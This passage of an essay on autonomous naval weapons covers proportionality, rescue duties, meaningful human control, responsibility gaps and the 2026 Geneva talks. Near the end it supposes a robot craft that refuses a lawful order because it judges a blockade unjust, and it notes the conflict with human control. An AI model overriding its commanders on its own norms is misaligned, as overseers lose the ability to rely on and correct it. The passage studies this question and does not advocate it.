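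A navy shouldn't be able to claim a vessel's right of passage for its craft and also excuse the craft as a weapon when it misses a surrender. Whether the craft is called a vessel or a weapon also matters less than the time between the last human decision and the attack. A torpedo crew judges the situation minutes before the strike, while the armed craft that Tärnholm and Liwång imagine might attack weeks after its launch. Sparrow and Lucas themselves doubt that a weapon is discriminating enough if the delay lasts days. *Twenty Seconds to Comply* also uses surrender to examine whether autonomous systems are weapons or platforms, meaning the ships and aircraft that carry weapons.

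### Proportionality and precautions at sea

Naval battles involve fewer civilians and units, which should make it easier for a machine to estimate the deaths an attack will cause and the advantage it will bring. How to weigh the deaths against the advantage still depends partly on moral theory, as Johansson argued about drones. Sparrow doubts that machines will understand the world well enough to make this judgment in the foreseeable future, while Lucas thinks they might eventually judge better than people.

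Sparrow and Lucas agree that the marine environment makes proportionality harder to calculate. Wind and tides can carry oil from a sunken ship to a distant reef or fishing ground, and people disagree about how much a reef is worth. Enemy deaths also count, in ethics if not in law. It would be wrong to bomb a barracks full of soldiers who pose no immediate threat if their government has already agreed to surrender the next day. A machine that had only the building's location and contents would not take the surrender into account. Sparrow and Lucas conclude that proportionality remains harder than discrimination for machines at sea.

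Under the San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement of the law of naval warfare, an attacker who is unsure about a target should take "all feasible measures" to find out more. What is feasible depends partly on the danger to the attacker's crew, and an uncrewed submarine has no crew to endanger. It might therefore have to release sensor buoys, surface, or use active sonar, which reveals the submarine's position by sending out a pulse of sound.

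Navies can reply that the craft is valuable and that losing it may endanger friendly sailors who rely on it. Sparrow and Lucas take both replies seriously. The craft's value alone seems a poor reason to torpedo a ship that might be a ferry. The danger to friendly sailors is a stronger reason, but it varies from mission to mission, so it can't justify a general permission to skip the checks.

### People in the water

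Sailors who survive a sinking are no longer combatants, and in cold water they may die within hours. Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention (1949) obliges the warring parties to take "all possible measures" after each engagement to search for and collect the shipwrecked and wounded. Sparrow, McLaughlin and Howard (2017), in *Naval robots and rescue*, point out that this duty might require no action if the only craft near enough to help is uncrewed and its designers gave it no means of helping.

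Sparrow and colleagues argue that the more complex the operations navies give to uncrewed craft, the stronger the case for requiring those craft to help rescue people at sea, though nobody expects this of a cruise missile. Seafarers developed the duty to rescue as a kind of mutual insurance, and it loses its value if the ships most likely to be nearby are exempt. A large autonomous craft probably couldn't take survivors aboard, but it could release inflatable rafts or a locator beacon. The captain of a crewed ship may refuse to stop if stopping would endanger the people aboard, so there is less excuse for an uncrewed craft to leave.

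The most practical objection to the proposal is that a beacon could reveal a submarine's position. Sparrow and colleagues mention, in another context, that submarines can already leave behind devices that transmit only after the submarine has left the area. A rescue beacon could work the same way, although some survivors would die because of the delay. Rafts do not need to transmit at all, and it is much easier to make room for them in a new design than in a finished hull.

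## What is meaningful human control, and who is responsible when it is missing?

When an armed underwater craft attacks weeks after its launch, nobody is watching it, but people designed it, armed it and chose where to send it. "Meaningful human control" is the requirement that these people keep enough control over the use of force to be morally responsible for it. The campaign group Article 36 first proposed the phrase. Most governments find it useful but disagree about how much control is enough.

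### How operators lose control

Johansson's 2018 article touches on "humans voluntarily stepping out of the decision loop". Tärnholm and Liwång quote this phrase and connect the behaviour with the speed of the technology and the advantage it offers in a tight situation. They cite other writers when they discuss responsibility.

The phrase continues her earlier warning in the KTH item, where she said "man becomes the weakest link" about an operator who is given a second drone to save money and then leaves quick decisions to the computer.

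Suppose an operator supervises several drones. Each drone sends a request for a decision about a possible target every ten minutes, and a proper check takes four minutes. Two drones give her eight minutes of work in every ten. A third brings this to twelve, so she can't check every request properly, however conscientious she is. She has to ignore some requests or approve them after only a glance.

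"Voluntarily" is therefore not quite the right word for many of these cases. An operator who switches to automatic mode because she is bored has made a choice, but when she has to switch because the staffing plan gives her three drones, the officer who wrote the plan made the choice.

Keeping a human operator doesn't solve the problem either. Albrecht, Braun and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, describe "rubber stamping", in which an operator approves a machine's decisions without the time or knowledge to assess them. Even experts with plenty of time can show automation bias, trusting the machine's output over their own better judgement. *Ethical analysis of AI-based systems for military use* identifies information overload and complacency as further problems with targeting advice from machines.

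### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give the most developed philosophical account of such control. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are morally responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. For example, an agoraphobic man who sees an injured stranger in the street may recognize that he has a reason to help but be unable to leave the house. Because he can't act on that reason, he isn't fully responsible for staying inside.

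Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to whole arrangements of people and machines, and propose two conditions. The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. Whether it meets this condition depends on how it would behave if circumstances were different, for example whether it would detect children at the target and then hold fire.

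Good results alone don't establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without a mistake. It turned out to be detecting snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. They need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to steer, but we trace the crash to the decision to drink before driving.

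Both conditions are necessary for control, but they don't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly sends an indiscriminate weapon into a city may have full control over it, in which case she is guilty of a deliberate crime.

### A craft that loses contact

Suppose a navy sends an armed craft to attack warships leaving an enemy port. The navy loses contact with it on day 5. On day 9 the two governments agree to a ceasefire, and on day 12 the craft torpedoes a frigate.

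Such a loss of contact is quite likely. Albrecht and colleagues point out that water absorbs radio waves, cables have limited range, and sound is slow. Sound travels about 1.5 kilometres per second in seawater, so sending a question 150 kilometres and getting an answer takes more than three minutes, and either message may fail to arrive.

The craft fails the tracking condition because it couldn't respond to the ceasefire, which gave its commander a decisive reason not to attack. It would have failed even if there had been no ceasefire and the frigate had been a lawful target, because it would have attacked either way. The attack would then have been lawful only by luck, just as the classifier was right about the wolves by luck.

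The Naval Postgraduate School, an American military university, has a project called *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*. It requires undersea vehicles to comply with their commander's intent for as long as they operate, while acknowledging that distance and long missions limit an operator's control. It is unclear which intent this means when the commander's intent changes during a mission. On day 12, the craft was still doing exactly what its commander had wanted on day 1, although she no longer wanted it.

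One remedy is a timer that disarms the craft after 48 hours without contact. It would have disarmed the craft on day 7, two days before the ceasefire. The craft could still respond too late to some changes. For example, news of a ceasefire on day 6 might not reach it in time. An enemy could also disarm it by blocking its communications for two days. The timer may be worth using despite these drawbacks. A navy can also choose a shorter mission or an emptier area, which fits Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's suggestion that designers can improve control by changing the surroundings as well as the machine. Their example is a separate lane for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists.

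Tracing gives a different result. If the commander knew that contact might fail for days and that she would answer for what followed, the attack traces back to her. She is then responsible for what the craft did, even though it was outside meaningful human control and she could do nothing on day 12.

The legal scholar Mark Roorda thinks that control before launch can be enough if commanders follow careful targeting procedures such as NATO's. The philosopher Peter Asaro requires a human decision close in time to each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control something from a distance, in time as well as space, but they doubt that procedures alone ensure that commanders understand the weapon. A general would have to judge, among other things, how well the weapon can follow the law in the place where it will be used, whether an enemy could take it over,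 and whether her staff could switch it off in time.

Albrecht and colleagues take the stricter view that people who decide only when and how to use a system lack meaningful control over it, because they don't control its individual decisions after launch. This seems too strict if it also applies to an ordinary homing torpedo, since little can change between its launch and the strike. But the armed craft, as Tärnholm and Liwång note, acts on information it gathers after launch.

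Crewed vessels can also lose contact with their commanders. In *On the moral responsibility of military robots*, Hellström (2012) assigns responsibility in invented war scenarios with and without robots, and a real case allows a similar comparison. On 4 May 1945 Admiral Dönitz ordered German submarines to stop fighting. The next day U-853 sank the American coal ship *Black Point* off Rhode Island, killing twelve men, perhaps because the order had never reached it. So it would be unfair to demand that an uncrewed craft always have its commander's current orders. But a crew that has lost contact might hear a news broadcast, or notice that ships have started sailing with their lights on, and decide to wait. Their captain can also answer for the decision afterwards.

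### Is the concept clear enough to become law?

In *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Swedish Defence Research Agency, Musco Eklund (2020) concludes that the concept is too undefined to support regulation. She compared the definitions that states and campaigners use and found seven recurring elements, including understanding the weapon, controlling the setting in which it operates, and being able to intervene. Almost everyone accepts these in general terms, but disagreements arise over specifics, such as whether control before launch can suffice and whether an operator must always be able to cancel an attack. She concludes that a treaty saying "humans must understand the weapon system" might restrain nobody.

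Musco Eklund argues that a rule on autonomous weapons would use one undefined concept, meaningful human control, to restrict an equally undefined class of weapons. Critics could reply that the laws of war already contain vague terms that work, such as "unnecessary suffering", but Musco Eklund answers that those terms belong to general principles, which apply to all weapons.

This is a good objection to a treaty that covers only autonomous weapons. It is weaker against a rule requiring human control over every weapon, which would be a general principle like the ban on unnecessary suffering. Musco Eklund herself thinks discussing control is more productive than trying to define the technology.

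Courts can also make vague standards more precise. She discusses a 2005 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights on Russian bombing in Chechnya. Neither the pilot nor the air controller knew that the authorities had announced a humanitarian corridor that day, and the controller couldn't see the area. The court found that Russia had violated the right to life. A craft that doesn't receive news of a ceasefire is in much the same position as that pilot. But Musco Eklund warns that states may not feel bound by a meaning that judges later read into a vague treaty.

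But states can also write precise rules about control when they want to. The 1907 treaty allows a drifting mine to stay dangerous for at most one hour after the person who laid it loses control of it, and it sets this limit without defining meaningful control. A modern rule could limit armed craft in the same way, allowing more time far from shipping lanes than near a ferry route.

### Who is responsible?

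Suppose the lost craft sinks a passenger ferry because its software misidentifies the ferry as a frigate. There is a responsibility gap if the harm is wrongful and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons create such gaps, because it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for a choice the machine made, and pointless to blame the machine.

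The commander is the most natural person to hold responsible. She is morally to blame if she ignored poor test results or sent the craft into a busy ferry route. Convicting her of a crime is harder. She meant to sink a frigate, and war crimes law generally requires an intent to attack civilians, though some tribunals have accepted recklessness. Officers can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but a machine cannot commit a crime.

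Because the operator could do nothing on day 12, her responsibility depends on what she did earlier. Van den Hoven has argued that people who work with automated systems must check beforehand that the system will let them do what they ought to do, as a pilot should before relying on a collision-avoidance system. That is a reasonable demand on a pilot, but a junior sailor whose superiors assign her three drones can hardly refuse the assignment, though she can report that the workload is impossible. Most of the blame therefore belongs higher up the chain of command.

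Designers usually understand the software best but may know little about where a navy will use it. They are to blame if they hide a known weakness, or if they make the system so opaque that users can't check it. Even then, they may not be legally liable. In 1988 the US Supreme Court considered the case of a Marine helicopter pilot who had drowned. His father blamed the escape hatch, which opened outwards against the water. The court ruled that military contractors are not liable for design defects if they follow reasonably precise government specifications and warn the government of dangers they know about.

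That leaves the state, which can be legally responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under Article 91 of the first Additional Protocol, a state is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and may have to pay compensation for violations. Holding the state responsible is the easiest way to help the ferry passengers' families, but it doesn't identify anyone who acted wrongly. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability, and the cruiser's captain later received a medal for his period in command. People had been in control of that ship throughout, so many people can be killed without anyone being held to account even when the weapons aren't autonomous.

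Several people can share responsibility for the same death, such as a designer who left out a warning, an official who cut testing short, and a commander who was careless about the route. It may therefore be a mistake to look for one culprit. Tärnholm and Liwång similarly want control throughout the decision process, with every decision traceable.

This reply also applies to a case Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present as a gap. In their example, the programmers know the weapon's limits but assume its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. No single person meets both parts of the tracing condition. But the programmers could have warned the commanders, and somebody decided how much training was enough, so the case looks more like shared negligence than harm for which nobody is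 responsible.

Sharing responsibility doesn't help if everyone acted reasonably. Suppose the craft passed thorough tests and then failed in a way nobody could have foreseen. If its commander knew some risk remained, she is responsible for accepting it, as she would be with any weapon. If nobody could have known of any remaining risk, the sinking resembles an accident caused by a hidden flaw in an ordinary torpedo, and it is doubtful that anyone should be blamed.

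The moral gap therefore seems fairly narrow. The gap in criminal law is wider, because several small faults by different people don't add up to one person's intent. *Just War and Robots' Killings* argues that responsibility isn't the crucial question, because how a weapon distributes risk matters more. That may be right for deciding whether a navy is permitted to use the craft, but the families of the dead would still want to know who was at fault.

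### Could the robot itself be responsible?

Johansson takes this possibility more seriously than Sparrow does. Two papers in *Autonomous Systems in Society and War* concern it. One relies on her moral Turing test, which leaves open whether a robot is conscious. For example, a judge might question a submarine captain and an uncrewed craft by text about why each held its fire. If the judge can't tell which is the machine, even after pressing both on their reasons, the craft should count as an agent.

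A weakness of the test is that an explanation may have nothing to do with the action. Chatbots can now write a plausible moral defence of almost any decision. A navy could connect a chatbot to a targeting system that the chatbot has no influence over, and the combination might pass. A better version would borrow from tracking: the judge would change the facts and see whether the craft's behaviour changes as its stated reasons imply.

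The other paper is about free will, by which Johansson means the kind that courts assume when they hold people responsible. She considers autonomy with respect to norms crucial, which roughly means that an agent can take its own position on the rules it follows. A craft that only chooses its route to the enemy port doesn't do that, but one that refuses a lawful order because it has concluded that the blockade is unjust might, although few navies would want such a craft.

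This kind of autonomy also conflicts with meaningful human control, because the more a robot follows its own norms, the less people can rely on it to track the reasons of those who sent it. It would therefore be most plausible to hold a robot responsible in the cases where people had the least control over it.

Using such a robot to close the responsibility gap would give the families something to blame, but punishment means little to a machine that has nothing to lose. It should not excuse the humans, because officers are still responsible for crimes they order or fail to prevent, even though their soldiers are full moral agents. Treating the robot as an agent might even strengthen the legal case against its commander, because the robot could then count as a subordinate capable of crime.

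The practical danger is that officers facing an inquiry would have a good reason to say that the machine decided. The International Committee of the Red Cross rules out this excuse in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, which holds that people cannot transfer responsibility for the use of force to machines. That is the right position for present weapons, which have no norms of their own. It is compatible with a weaker idea, which Tärnholm and Liwång take from another writer, that a machine can be accountable without being responsible. Investigators could, for example, require a craft to keep records that explain its choices.

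The 2018 article probably doesn't depend on these papers. Tärnholm and Liwång don't cite it for any point that requires a robot to be an agent. The point they cite about people leaving the decision loop makes more sense if the decision properly belonged to a human to begin with.

### The talks in Geneva

In November 2026 the 128 parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons tried to agree on how to address autonomous weapons. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four others wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's reporting. Most states supported a binding treaty, but the convention works by consensus, and Russia still objected after an all-night session. Early on 21 November the conference settled for a weaker mandate, which asks states "to elaborate by consensus"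 an instrument that might not be legally binding. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) says the United States and Israel, as well as Russia, were responsible for weakening the mandate.

The consensus rule gives the states most interested in building these weapons a veto over any definition of control. Musco Eklund predicted in 2020 that the United States and Russia would join a binding agreement only if it was ambiguous. The other states could write a stricter treaty among themselves, as many did for landmines in 1997. She worries that this would leave the states outside it free to use the weapons within existing law, but they are already free to do so. If the treaty set a definite limit on how long a weapon can operate without contact, it would at least bind the navies that signed it.
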